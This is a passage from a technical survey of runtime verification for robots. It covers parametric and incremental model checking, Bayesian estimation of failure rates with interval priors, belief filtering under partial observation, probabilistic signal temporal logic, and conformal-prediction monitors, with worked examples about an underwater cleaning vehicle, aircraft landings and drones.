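4. A model checker computes the expected number of accurate measurements and the expected energy for each combination of speed and active sensors.
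5. Among the combinations that meet both requirements, the vehicle adopts the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and slowness.

Suppose a single sensor takes five measurements per second, all accurate. At 2.5 metres per second, the vehicle covers ten metres in four seconds and gets exactly 20 measurements. If the sensor's rate drops to four per second, the vehicle must slow to two metres per second or turn on a second sensor. Gerasimou and colleagues ran 24 simulated scenarios with three, four or six sensors, some of which slowed down or failed during the mission.

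### Checking a model every few seconds

Three sensors and, say, 20 possible speeds give 160 combinations. Checking all of them every five seconds leaves about 31 milliseconds for each. Standard model checkers are meant for engineers who can wait longer than that.

Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011), in *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, proposed doing the expensive part before deployment. The three-state cleaning model shows how. Write d for the probability that an attempt causes damage and r for the probability of a retry. The equation for the risk is x = d + rx, so

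x = d / (1 − r).

In parametric model checking, engineers derive this formula once, on shore. When tougher growth raises r from 0.28 to 0.68, the vehicle only has to replace 0.02 / 0.72 with 0.02 / 0.32. Larger models have longer formulas, but evaluating one is still much quicker than exploring the whole model again.

A longer paper by Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, measured the time saved on 128 random Markov chains with 50 to 500 states and about 40 changeable probabilities each. Evaluating a formula took nearly the same time at every size. PRISM and MRMC, two standard model checkers, slowed down quickly as the models grew and took orders of magnitude longer.

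Deriving the formulas can be slow. For models with 100 states and up to 45 changeable probabilities, the tool never needed more than five minutes, but a second algorithm nearly filled eight gigabytes of memory on models with only 30 states. Even hours of computation on shore hardly matter for a robot. Engineers must also know in advance which probabilities can change, which is a more serious restriction, and Filieri and colleagues say the method becomes impractical if many can. The method also poorly suits models with choices, called Markov decision processes. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues write in *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that the computation grows exponentially for these models, and that the formulas cannot handle changes in a model's structure.

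Incremental checking avoids some of these limits by keeping the results of the last check and recomputing only what a change affects. The program divides the model into groups of states that can all reach one another, such as "cleaning" and "preparing to retry" at one chain. Suppose the vehicle visits six chains in order and revises its estimates for chain 3. The risk from chain 3 onward changes, as does the risk from chains 1 and 2, because they lead to chain 3. The risk from chain 4 onward stays the same, so the program can reuse the old result. Calinescu and colleagues report that one technique of this kind cut verification time by up to two orders of magnitude.

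Forejt and colleagues extended the approach to certain changes of structure, such as a change in the number of messages a device sends before it claims a network address. Their program rebuilds only the affected states, then starts its search for the best or worst policy from the policy it found last time. The savings in the two stages differed a lot:

| Series of models | Building, before → after (s) | Solving, before → after (s) |
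|---|---|---|
| "mer", largest series | 4,376 → 358 | 696 → 683 |
| "zeroconf", largest series | 854 → 314 | 9,334 → 4,218 |

In the first row, building became 12 times faster, but the whole job became only about five times faster because solving hardly improved. In one of the smaller series, solving took slightly longer than before.

Gerasimou and colleagues added three techniques that work with any model checker. The vehicle can store recent results and reuse them when the same conditions return. It can use idle time to check conditions that are likely to come next. It can also stop searching once it finds a good enough configuration, though it may miss a better one.

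### Learning a rate from a few events

Fast checks still need accurate rates, but a robot at a new site has few observations from which to estimate them. Suppose three cleaning attempts fail during the vehicle's first 30 minutes of cleaning. The observed rate is 0.1 failures per minute, but earlier trials suggested 0.03. Neither rate is reliable on its own, because the new one is based on only three events and the earlier one doesn't account for the tougher growth at the new site.

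Zhao and colleagues combine the two with Bayes' theorem. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of n failures in time t is

(λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!.

For the belief before the mission, called the prior, they use a gamma distribution. This is a flexible curve over positive numbers, proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ), with mean α/β. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions. Leaving out constant factors, the result is

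λ^(α+n−1) e^(−(β+t)λ),

which is another gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + t in place of β. Its mean, the updated estimate, is therefore (α + n)/(β + t). Now write λ₀ for the prior mean α/β and t₀ for β. The estimate becomes

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t) = [t₀ / (t₀ + t)] × λ₀ + [t / (t₀ + t)] × (n / t).

This is a weighted average of the prior rate λ₀ and the observed rate n/t. The weight t₀ is the number of minutes of observation that the prior counts for. If the earlier trials count as much as 15 minutes of cleaning at the new site, then after 30 minutes with 3 failures the prior gets a third of the weight and the estimate is (15 × 0.03 + 3) / 45, or about 0.077 failures per minute. After 300 minutes with 30 failures, the prior has less than 5% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.097.

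### A range of priors

Choosing λ₀ and t₀ is hard, and several experts may propose different values. Zhao and colleagues therefore allow a range for each. Let the prior rate lie between 0.01 and 0.05 per minute and its weight between 10 and 20 minutes, with three failures in 30 minutes as before. The extreme combinations give these estimates:

| Prior rate | Weight of 10 minutes | Weight of 20 minutes |
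|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0775 | 0.0640 |
| 0.05 | 0.0875 | 0.0800 |

The updated rate thus lies between 0.064 and 0.0875. A higher prior rate raises the estimate, so the lower end uses 0.01 and the upper end 0.05. The effect of the prior's weight depends on the observed rate, which is 0.1 here. This is above every prior rate, so a heavier prior lowers the estimate. The lower end therefore uses 20 minutes, (20 × 0.01 + 3)/50, and the upper end 10 minutes, (10 × 0.05 + 3)/40. If the observed rate had fallen inside the prior range, the heavier weight would have given both ends.

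More data narrow the range, which runs only from 0.094 to 0.098 after 30 failures in 300 minutes. Strong trust in a bad prior widens it. If the prior is given as much weight as 100 to 200 minutes of data, three failures in 30 minutes give a range from 0.022 to 0.062, far below the observed rate of 0.1. In experiments with a known true rate, Zhao and colleagues likewise found that estimates needed many more observations to recover from a wide, strongly trusted prior on the wrong side of the true rate. If the true rate shifts, they suggest adding a method that detects the change.

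The interval covers disagreement about the prior but not the chance variation in the data. Three failures are weak evidence whatever the prior. For example, at the lower end of the range, where the estimate is 0.064, the updated distribution has a standard deviation of 0.036. Yet if all the experts agreed on one prior, the interval would shrink to a single number even after only three failures. The true rate can therefore easily lie outside the interval, and a robot that treats its ends as hard limits will underestimate the uncertainty early in a mission.

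### From ranges of rates to a verdict

The vehicle still has to use the rates to compute the quantities that its requirements limit. In a continuous-time Markov chain, any of several events can end a state, each with its own rate. If these rates add up to R, the vehicle leaves the state within time t with probability 1 − e^(−Rt), and the probability that a particular event ends the state is that event's rate divided by R.

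Each cleaning attempt can end in success, failure or damage, which occur at rates c, f and d. If the vehicle retries after every failure, the probability that it eventually causes damage at this chain is d/(c + d), and the expected number of attempts is 1 + f/(c + d). The failure rate cancels out of the first formula, so it affects energy use but not the risk of damage. If c + d is 0.07 per minute, the range of 0.064 to 0.0875 for f gives an average of 1.9 to 2.25 attempts.

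For the damage requirement, suppose c is between 0.05 and 0.10 per minute and d is between 0.001 and 0.003. The risk is lowest with fast cleaning and rare damage, at 0.001/0.101, or 1.0%. It is highest with slow cleaning and frequent damage, at 0.003/0.053, or 5.7%. A model that used only the midpoint of each range would give 2.6%, and the vehicle would go ahead with no warning that the risk might exceed the 5% limit.

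The main objection to earlier work on re-checking models is that it relies on single estimates of the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues argue that these estimates always contain errors, that verification can amplify the errors because the models are nonlinear, and that a robot may then reconfigure itself wrongly. They instead use an interval continuous-time Markov chain, which gives transition rates as ranges. The model checker then returns a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, and a cautious robot compares the worse bound with the limit set by the requirement.

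### Six chains in a simulated wind farm

Zhao and colleagues tried the whole loop on the vehicle that inspects and cleans mooring chains, in a simulator built on open-source software for marine robots. The simulated vehicle visits six chains arranged in a hexagon. Its requirements are:

- The probability of damage must stay within the 5% limit.
- The expected energy consumption must not exceed the energy left in the vehicle.
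- Within these two limits, the vehicle should clean as many chains as possible.

Before the mission, the engineers fix the structure of the model and the rates of inspecting, travelling and preparing for a retry, which depend less on the state of the chains. The vehicle learns the rate of failed attempts by the interval method above. Each chain can be cleaned successfully at most once and should never be damaged, so the rates of successful cleaning and damage come from a separate estimator for events that have not been observed.

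A configuration is a list of yes-or-no choices, one for each remaining chain. With six chains there are 2⁶, or 64, configurations. The number halves each time the vehicle moves to the next chain, to 32 at the second and 16 at the third. When the vehicle considers a cleaning attempt, only configurations that include the current chain matter, which leaves eight at chain 3. (The paper's account of computing time nevertheless gives the full 64 and 32 for the first two chains.)

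At chain 3, the vehicle needed three attempts, and it re-checked the model before each one.

| Attempt at chain 3 | Feasible configurations | Chosen | Chains it would clean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 8 | 1 | 4 | failed |
| Second | 2 to 8 | 3 | 3 | failed |
| Third | 4 to 8 | 5 | 3 | succeeded |

Before the first attempt, all eight configurations met both limits, so the vehicle chose configuration 1, which would clean every remaining chain. The attempt failed, which used energy and lowered the vehicle's estimate of how reliably it could clean, so configuration 1 no longer met the requirements. Configurations 2, 3 and 5 now tied for the most chains cleaned, and the vehicle picked 3 at random. After another failure, 2 and 3 no longer met the requirements either, and 5 was the best of those left.

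If no configuration that includes the current chain is feasible, the vehicle skips that chain. The choices for later chains are provisional because the vehicle checks again at every attempt. By the time it was cleaning the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one, and found one that did not need cleaning.

PRISM-PSY, the model checker for interval models, used nearly all the computing time. Estimating the rates and choosing the best configuration took a negligible share. The times varied little over ten runs, and Zhao and colleagues consider them reasonable for this mission. Each additional chain doubles the number of configurations, so ten chains would have 1,024 and 20 would have more than a million. A longer mission would therefore need a more efficient search. The precomputed formulas described earlier do not solve this directly, because Filieri and colleagues designed them for models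 with discrete steps and a single value for each parameter.

Intervals also make the robot more cautious, sometimes more than necessary. In the example with a risk of 1.0% to 5.7% per chain, three dirty chains give a total risk between 2.9% and 16%. The vehicle would have to leave some of them dirty even if the true total were 2.9%. This lowers the chance of damage, but the skipped chains then need a second mission. A wider prior lowers the chance of damage further but leaves more chains dirty.

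The study shows that the loop can run and that its decisions respond sensibly to failed attempts. It is weaker evidence that the computed risks are right, because the vehicle, the sea and the failures were simulated and the detailed results come from one mission. A stronger test would be to run thousands of simulated missions with known rates, count how often the true risk fell within the computed bounds, and compare the vehicle with one that used single estimates.

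Zhao and colleagues mention that the computation grows with the number of unknown rates, that building the model takes expertise, and that even rough priors can be hard to justify. Another weakness is that the model's structure is fixed. If the vehicle can get caught in an abandoned fishing net and the model has no state for that, updating the rates will not add one. A count of all failed missions would at least include the missions that failed this way.

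### Model checking on working robots

Robots in service have run model checkers repeatedly, although mostly to make plans. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a long-term project in which mobile robots worked in offices and care homes, and their control software reran model checking as the map of the building changed. In a trial at sea, an underwater vehicle collected data from a network of sensors using plans from a probabilistic model checker, which outperformed existing hand-designed plans. Both cases suggest that the computation is practical outside a simulator. However, better plans do not show that the probabilities used to make them are accurate, and checking a 5% limit depends on those probabilities.

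Some robots also need more than one kind of model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework that checks several connected models together and can estimate their parameters from expert knowledge, logs and data gathered during operation. In one example, a robot arm helps a person with limited mobility put on a coat. A continuous-time model gives the probability that the arm picks the coat off its peg within 90 seconds. This probability depends on the lighting and the position of the peg.

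Two other models describe the software that watches the person, which has a fast classifier of medium accuracy and a slower, more accurate one. How often the software uses each classifier depends on how accurate the monitoring is, and that accuracy depends on which classifier it uses, so neither model can be checked alone. The probability of picking up the coat and the accuracy of the monitoring are inputs to a fourth model, which determines whether the robot should dress the person quickly or slowly. Going slowly is more likely to succeed if the person is uncomfortable, but the robot can only infer discomfort from the classifiers' output.

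## Estimating risk when the sensors do not show the true state

A model checker can compute the risk from the robot's current state only if that state is known. If no sensor measures an actuator's condition, for example, the monitor must first estimate the probability that the actuator still works.

A single reading is rarely enough to determine the system's true state. A sequence of readings provides much more information, especially when combined with a model of how the system moves from state to state. For example, if a sonar reading jumps by five metres in a tenth of a second, the cause is more likely to be a sensor error than movement of the vehicle.

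### A fault that no sensor reports

*Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems* (Wilcox, 2010), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Brian Williams, studies a system that steers a car back into its lane when the driver drifts out of it. One requirement is that after the steering actuator fails, the system must never take control of the car again. The monitor can observe when the system takes control, but it must infer a failure from indirect evidence, such as a growing difference between the commanded and actual steering.

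Wilcox gives the actuator four modes: idle, actuating, broken, and "unknown", which covers unmodelled faults. A broken actuator has a 10% chance of working again in each time step. She turns the requirement into an automaton, a small state machine that reads events and tracks only what affects the verdict. Its states are "no failure so far", "failure, but no control since" and "violated".

The monitor must estimate the actuator's mode and the requirement's state together, because the present mode does not determine whether the requirement still holds. An actuator that works now may have been broken two steps ago, when the system took control. The monitor keeps one belief over pairs, such as "actuating, no failure so far" and "actuating, violated". At each step, it uses the transition probabilities to predict the next pairs, then gives more weight to the pairs that make the new observation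 more likely. The total probability of all pairs without "violated" is the probability that the requirement still holds. If the monitor assigns a 3% probability to a failure when the system takes control, it reports a 3% probability of a violation, and later readings can raise or lower that figure.

On a 2010-era computer, the monitor processed 200,000 observations of normal driving in 7.2 seconds, or 36 microseconds each. It calculated a probability of more than 99.99% that the requirement held. A simpler method that tracks every possible history ran out of memory after nine observations. When Wilcox fed in sequences with a fault, the monitor reported a violation with 100% probability and no delay.

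Those sequences were easy, though, because Wilcox defines a fault sequence as one in which every explanation that fits the observations includes a failure. The correct answer was therefore certain, and she reports no results for ambiguous evidence, where a probability would be most useful. The model was also very small. The work per update can grow with the square of the number of pairs, and Wilcox expects the exact method to be too slow for systems with millions of states.

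### Missing events

*Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) deals instead with gaps in the recorded trace. Recording every event slows a program down, so some monitors skip events, and a violation may have occurred in one of the resulting gaps.

Their method fills the gaps with a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states are invisible but produce observable events with known probabilities. As in Wilcox's thesis, the monitor keeps a belief over pairs of a model state and a requirement state. At a gap, the monitor has no event to compare with its prediction, so it averages over all the events that could have happened. If the gap's length is uncertain, it also averages over the possible lengths.

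The test case is a simulated Mars rover with two instruments. The requirement is that every command eventually succeeds, with no failure report in between. In a small illustrative model from Stoller and colleagues, an instrument reports a result for 93% of the commands it receives, and 97% of those results are successes. If the log shows a command reaching the instrument and then one missing event, the probability that the missing event was a success is 0.93 × 0.97, or about 0.90. If the next logged event is a new command, the estimate rises to 0.97, because the instrument must have reported a result. Otherwise, the missing event would have been the new command, and the next logged event would have been its delivery.

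Stoller and colleagues evaluated the method on 200 simulated traces of 200 commands each, about half of which violated the requirement. They learned a six-state model from half of the traces and tested it on the rest after replacing 47% of the events with gaps. They then grouped the test cases by their estimated probability of satisfying the requirement and compared each group's average estimate with the share that did satisfy it. The difference averaged 2 percentage points. It was 31 points when they ignored the gaps and treated the remaining events as a complete trace.

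This is a large improvement, but a monitor that ignored the trace and always reported the overall share of satisfying runs would also score close to zero. The result shows that the estimates were right on average, but not how well they separated good runs from bad ones. The setup also made the task easier. The monitor had the exact length of each gap, and Stoller and colleagues used the complete traces to assign each missing event to the right command, which would be impossible in real operation. They did this to isolate this source of error, which they left for later work.

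Their estimate concerns what has already happened. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime verification in uncertain environment based on probabilistic model learning*, use a hidden Markov model to predict the rest of the run. They learn the model from old logs, combine it with an automaton for the requirement, and compute the probability, from each combined state, that the run will satisfy the requirement. During the mission the monitor only has to look up this probability, and it can warn when the probability falls below a threshold. One of their examples is a drone that reports its position to a control tower while mountains or interference may block the signal.

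A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of states, so it cannot represent some protocols, such as one in which every "push" needs a matching "pop" however deeply they are nested. Trace expressions, a notation for sets of permitted event sequences, can represent such protocols. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) revises a 2022 version of the notation that attached a probability to each transition. The new version leaves the trace expression unchanged and lists the probabilities separately, with one distribution for each set of events that can occur next.

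In the main example, mission control sends a Mars rover a message every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting on its own, 90% of the messages are simple pings, 5% are orders to travel at maximum speed, 3% are orders to stop and 2% are orders to travel at low speed. If a message fails to arrive and the rover carries on as before, there is a 90% chance that it is in the right mode and a 3% chance that it should have stopped.

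Updating the estimate after the gap is less straightforward. In another example, several rovers exchange messages and the monitor misses the first one, which was message 1 with probability 0.7 or message 4 with probability 0.3. The monitor then observes message 2, which the protocol permits only after message 1. An ordinary filter would conclude that the first message was certainly message 1. Ancona and colleagues keep the probability at 0.7, because the first message could have been message 4 and message 2 a breach of the protocol. A monitor that looks for breaches should allow for this, but 0.7 is too low in most cases because it does not account for how rare breaches are. If a rover sent message 2 by mistake after message 4 once in a thousand times, and message 2 has its stated probability of 0.6 after message 1, the probability that the first message was message 1 would be above 99.9%.

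The paper also defines a second calculation, which multiplies in the probability of each observed event and gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the whole sequence. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for a protocol translated from a hidden Markov model, this calculation gives the same numbers as the standard algorithm for such models.

Each gap must stand for exactly one missing event, a stricter requirement than in the method of Stoller and colleagues. The number of explanations can also grow quickly, and in the rover example two gaps in a row already give four. Ancona and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several monitors and letting nearby rovers compare the messages they received. They have published proof-of-concept code but no measurements of speed or accuracy.

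### Updating a belief during a landing

All of these methods rest on Bayesian filtering, which repeats two steps for each reading. It first moves the belief forward with the transition probabilities, then corrects it with the reading. For a reading z, the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

(probability of reading z in s′) × Σ (old belief in s) × (probability of moving from s to s′),

where the sum runs over all states s. The monitor then divides by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1.

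In the landing example of Junges and colleagues, the maintenance vehicle starts beside the runway and may cross it. Suppose for now that the vehicle is moving off and will be on the runway at the next time step with probability 1/2. The airplane's camera then reports "on the runway". At this distance, it gives that report with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is on the runway and 1/3 if the vehicle is still beside it.

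| Vehicle's position | Prediction | Probability of the report | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beside the runway | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4/13 |
| on the runway | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 9/13 |

The products add up to 13/24. Dividing by this total gives beliefs of 4/13, or 31%, and 9/13, or 69%.

To get a risk estimate, the monitor needs the risk of each state, which a model checker can compute beforehand. With invented risks of 0.02 if the vehicle is beside the runway and 0.30 if it is on the runway, the estimate is

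4/13 × 0.02 + 9/13 × 0.30 ≈ 0.21.

A monitor that took the camera's report as fact would give 0.30, and one that ignored the camera would give 0.16.

The airplane then comes closer, where its camera is more accurate, and the camera reports the vehicle on the far side. The belief that the vehicle has crossed rises to 99.9%, and the belief that it is on the runway drops to 0.01%. The belief that it never left its starting place is zero, because the camera never confuses the two sides at this distance. An airplane that aborts its landing whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1 would have turned away one reading earlier, before the new reading lowered the estimate.

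The update takes little computation for a Markov chain. The monitor stores one number per state, goes through the transitions once per reading, and can discard earlier readings.

### When one belief becomes many

The calculation assumed that the vehicle was moving off, but the model also lets the driver choose to wait. If the driver waits, the vehicle is certainly still beside the runway after the camera's first "on the runway" report, and the risk is 0.02, compared with 0.21 if the driver moves off. The monitor has to keep both beliefs and report the higher risk.

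The difference can matter even when the camera's report is reassuring. In the example from Junges and colleagues, the probability that a vehicle is on the runway after the third reading is the 0.01% above under one set of choices and 2.9% under another, for exactly the same readings.

Each belief branches again at the next step. If a belief covers ten possible states with two choices in each, it can have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, successors. Many of these are unnecessary because the risk estimate is a weighted average, so a belief that is a mixture of other beliefs cannot have a higher risk than the riskiest of them. If each belief is treated as a point, the monitor has to keep only the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

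There can also be too many corners to track. Junges and colleagues construct a family of models with 2n + 1 states that need 2ⁿ corners. Apart from the starting state, the states form n pairs, each with a "high" and a "low" state. Each pair holds 1/n of the probability. The choices determine whether that share is in the high or the low state, and the observations do not reveal which. Every pattern of highs and lows is a separate corner, so with 41 states the monitor would have to track more than a million beliefs.

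The monitor also cannot keep only the beliefs that look most dangerous now. In some models, any belief it discards could become the most dangerous one under some continuation of the trace, and the monitor would then underestimate the risk.

Rounding small probabilities down to zero is unsafe too. Suppose the monitor assigns a probability of 0.001 to the vehicle having stalled on the runway, and drops this possibility to save memory. Three readings then arrive, each ten times as likely if the vehicle has stalled. The correct probability is now about 50%, but the monitor's estimate is still zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. In an example from Junges and colleagues, the monitor drops a state with probability 1/4, then receives an observation that only this state could produce, and concludes that the trace is impossible. They point out that the error from such pruning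 has no upper limit.

### Sending the wrong paths back to the start

Junges and colleagues avoid the explosion by not computing beliefs at all. They turn the question into a reachability probability, which an ordinary model checker can compute. For this they build a new model from the old one and the trace:

1. Make a copy of every state for each reading in the trace, so that a path moves from one copy to the next as time passes.
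2. Wherever the observation in a state contradicts the reading at that time, send the path back to the start.
3. After the last reading, let each remaining path end in "danger" with a probability equal to the risk of its final state, and in "no danger" otherwise.

The probability of reaching "danger" is the risk estimate. For the camera's first "on the runway" report and a vehicle that moves off, call this probability x. A path is beside the runway and fits the report with probability 1/6, and it is on the runway and fits the report with probability 3/8. With the remaining probability of 11/24, it contradicts the report and starts again. So

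x = 1/6 × 0.02 + 3/8 × 0.30 + 11/24 × x,

which gives x ≈ 0.21, as before. The restarts do the same job as dividing by 13/24 in the filter, since only paths that fit the reading ever reach an end.

The advantage appears when the model has choices. A model checker can find the choices that make "danger" most likely by solving a set of linear inequalities, without listing the beliefs that the choices produce. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the length of the trace. However, the new model grows with every reading, whereas a filter that tracks few beliefs takes no longer to process later readings.

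Junges and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of problem: the landing, a robot that must recharge before its battery runs out, and a robot that must avoid another robot. For each model they generated 50 random traces of up to 500 readings and allowed one second per reading. The filter kept only the corner beliefs. For the second method, which they call unrolling, they tried an exact solver and a faster iterative one. The table shows how many traces each method completed and its average total time for 500 readings on those traces.

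| Model | States | Filter | Unrolling, exact | Unrolling, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 (3.7 s) | 50 (7.5 s) | 50 (0.4 s) |
| Landing, sensor with two modes | 41,820 | 0 | 11 (21.3 s) | 50 (0.9 s) |
| Recharging, simple sensor | 45,073 | 50 (3.4 s) | 50 (5.6 s) | 50 (0.5 s) |
| Avoidance, hidden intention | 377,101 | 50 (5.1 s) | 45 (22.4 s) | 43 (0.5 s) |
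| Avoidance, limited view | 2,161 | 1 (4.3 s) | 49 (4.9 s) | 35 (0.7 s) |

The filter was faster than exact unrolling in three of these cases and was the only method to complete every trace of the largest model, but it failed almost completely on the smallest. Its performance depends less on the size of the model than on the number of states that remain possible after the readings. In the largest model, the monitor observes everything except the other robot's intention, so only three or four states fit the trace at any time. In the smallest, the other robot can be out of view, which leaves many more positions possible.

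The iterative solver was fastest on average but timed out on some traces. Junges and colleagues explain that unlikely traces are numerically hard for it. When a trace is unlikely, nearly every path in the new model returns to the start, so the solver needs many iterations to converge. This weakness matters for a safety monitor because unusual readings are often the first sign that something is wrong. A robot could run the filter alongside the solver and use whichever result arrives first.

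These experiments measure only speed. The traces came from the same models that the monitors used, so the models were guaranteed to be correct. A real camera may be wrong more often than its model assumes, and then the belief will be wrong too. Skurka and colleagues address this by learning the model from recorded runs and using probability ranges instead of exact values.

The worst-case rule can also make the estimate too high. The monitor considers every pattern of choices that could have produced the trace, even those that make the readings very unlikely. For example, it bases its estimate on a reckless driver if that gives the higher risk, even when a reckless driver would produce these camera reports once in a million times and a careful driver would produce them half the time. This is defensible without any data on drivers, but it could lead to many aborted landings, and the experiments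 did not count false alarms.

### Requirements about estimates and forecasts

The states so far came from a finite list. A drone's altitude is a continuous quantity, and most drones already estimate such quantities with a Kalman filter. This is a Bayesian filter that represents the belief as a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation. In *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Tiger and Heintz, 2020), the logic ProbSTL lets engineers write requirements directly about these beliefs, for example

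G (Pr(altitude > 3) ≥ 0.95),

or "at every moment, the probability that the altitude is above three metres is at least 0.95". A formula can also refer to a forecast, such as the altitude two seconds from now.

Tiger and Heintz tested four alarm rules on a simulated drone that must stay above three metres to avoid people's heads. Its altitude swings between 2.7 and 3.7 metres, and the standard deviation of its sensor error varies between 1 and 40 centimetres. The table shows how often each rule missed a real violation and how often it raised an alarm when the altitude was safe.

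| The monitor gives an alarm unless | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the raw reading is above 3 m | 31.7% | 7.4% |
| the filter's mean is above 3 m | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| the filter's mean is above 3.78 m | 0% | 65.6% |
| the probability of being above 3 m exceeds 95% | 0.15% | 18.7% |

The last rule works like a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. For a bell curve, 95% corresponds to 1.64 standard deviations, so the margin is about 1.6 centimetres when the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 centimetre and 66 centimetres when it is 40. The fixed margin in the third rule must always be large enough for the worst case.

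That comparison puts the fixed margin at an unnecessary disadvantage. The margin's threshold of 3.78 metres is above the drone's highest true altitude, so even a perfect estimate would have caused a constant alarm. A drone that usually flew at five metres would have had far fewer false alarms under this rule. The comparison with the second rule is more informative. Using the whole belief instead of only its mean cut missed violations from 13.3% to 0.15% but nearly tripled false alarms.

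ProbSTL can also help detect violations between readings. If readings arrive once per second, the drone can dip below three metres for 0.4 seconds without any reading showing it. The filter can estimate the altitude between readings, though with more uncertainty, and the monitor can check the formula at those times too. This catches more short dips but also causes more false alarms.

In this formula the probability is inside "always", whereas in the first section's formulas it was in front. The two requirements can differ a lot. Suppose the drone has a 99% probability of being high enough at each of ten moments, and the errors are independent. It then meets the requirement "at every moment, the probability is at least 0.99", but the probability that it is high enough at all ten moments is only 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

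The same difference affects the stochastic robustness measure that Ilyes, Ho and Lahijanian (2022) propose in *Stochastic Robustness Interval for Motion Planning with Signal Temporal Logic*. Unlike an ordinary robustness value, their measure scores a predicted path whose position at each moment is a belief. It is the lower end of an interval between 0 and 1, which they build up from the parts of the formula:

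- For a simple condition, such as being inside the charging area, both ends are the probability that the condition holds.
- For "A and B", the lower end is the sum of the two lower ends minus 1, or zero if that is negative. The upper end is the smaller of the two upper ends.
- For "always", each end is the lowest value over the time window. For "eventually", it is the highest.

If A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.8, the probability of "A and B" is between 0.7 and 0.8, whether or not the two are independent.

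In one example, a robot must reach a goal within six seconds without hitting an obstacle. Its path has an interval of 0.72 to 0.91. With more noise in the robot's movement, the interval drops to 0.52 to 0.85. With a deadline of four seconds, both ends are zero, because the robot needs more than five seconds to reach the goal. Ilyes and colleagues also define a version of the interval for unfinished paths, which bounds the score that any continuation could achieve.

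They prove that a path with a score of 1 satisfies its requirement with probability 1. A score below 1 is not a guaranteed probability. For the ten moments above, the rule for "always" gives 0.99, while the true probability is about 0.90. The score suits its original purpose of choosing between plans, such as one that scores 0.96 and one that scores 0.71 because it passes close to a puddle. A monitor that must enforce a 5% limit on the whole mission needs a different calculation.

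Both methods also depend on beliefs that reflect the real uncertainty. Tiger and Heintz tested this with a detailed simulator of a commercial drone, the DJI M100, which had to stay inside a rectangular area. The monitor gave an alarm if the probability that the drone would be in the area one second later was 95% or less. In one flight, the drone flew quickly toward the boundary and stopped 1.5 metres short of it. The monitor gave an alarm anyway, because its filter assumed that the drone would roughly keep its speed rather than brake. The drone's actual positions were far outside the regions that should have contained them with 95% probability.

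Tiger and Heintz therefore added a formula that checks the forecasts. It requires at least 95% of the current belief to lie within the 95% range that the filter predicted one second earlier. Two of the five test flights, both with fast movement, violated it. The filter may have assumed too little noise, the controller may have allowed too much speed, or an outside force such as wind may have pushed the drone. The formula detects the mismatch but cannot identify the cause.

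## Predicting the outcome with error margins calibrated on past runs

In Tiger and Heintz's drone test, the filter's 95% regions were too small. Engineers can also set the size of such a region from the errors on past flights. If the position forecast one second ahead was within 1.5 metres of the true position on 95 of 100 past flights, 1.5 metres is a reasonable margin for the next flight, whatever caused the errors.

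Lindemann and colleagues turned this idea into a runtime verification method for systems that nobody can model well, such as cars with machine-learned perception. Neural networks are hard to interpret and generalize poorly to unfamiliar settings, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* points out, so engineers can rarely write a trustworthy Markov model of a robot that a network controls. Earlier predictive monitors gave guarantees only if the engineers knew the system exactly or made strong assumptions about the predictor. Lindemann and colleagues allow any predictor and use conformal prediction to bound its error. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the margin is then wide and the monitor gives few verdicts.

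### From past errors to a guaranteed margin

The method has five steps:

1. Record many runs of the robot and split them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a predictor on the training set. It takes the trace so far and forecasts the rest of the run.
3. Cut each calibration run off at the moment when the monitor will make its forecast, and let the predictor forecast the rest. Compute the robustness value of the forecast and subtract the robustness value of what really happened. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
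4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. With k calibration runs and an allowed failure probability δ, the margin is the error at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
5. During the mission, subtract this margin from the predicted robustness value. If the result is positive, report "satisfied".

If the underwater vehicle has 99 calibration runs and its operator wants 95% coverage, the margin is the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose this error is 0.5 metres. When the predictor forecasts a clearance of 0.8 metres beyond the minimum distance from the chain, the monitor guarantees a clearance of at least 0.3 metres, with 95% coverage. When the forecast is 0.4 metres, the lower bound is −0.1 metres and the monitor gives no verdict. It cannot report a violation, because the true clearance may well be 0.4 metres or more. To report one, it would need a second margin, calculated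 from forecasts that were too pessimistic.

The proof works by ranking the new mission's error together with the 99 recorded ones. If all 100 missions are independent and come from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no larger than the margin. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the predictor.

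A finite error margin requires at least 19 calibration runs for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. With 18 runs and 95% coverage, the formula sets the margin to the 19th smallest error, but there are only 18 errors, so the margin becomes infinite.

### Forecasting the value or forecasting the states

This is the direct variant, which calibrates the error of the robustness value itself. In the indirect variant, the monitor puts a margin around each forecast state and computes the robustness value for the worst states within those margins.

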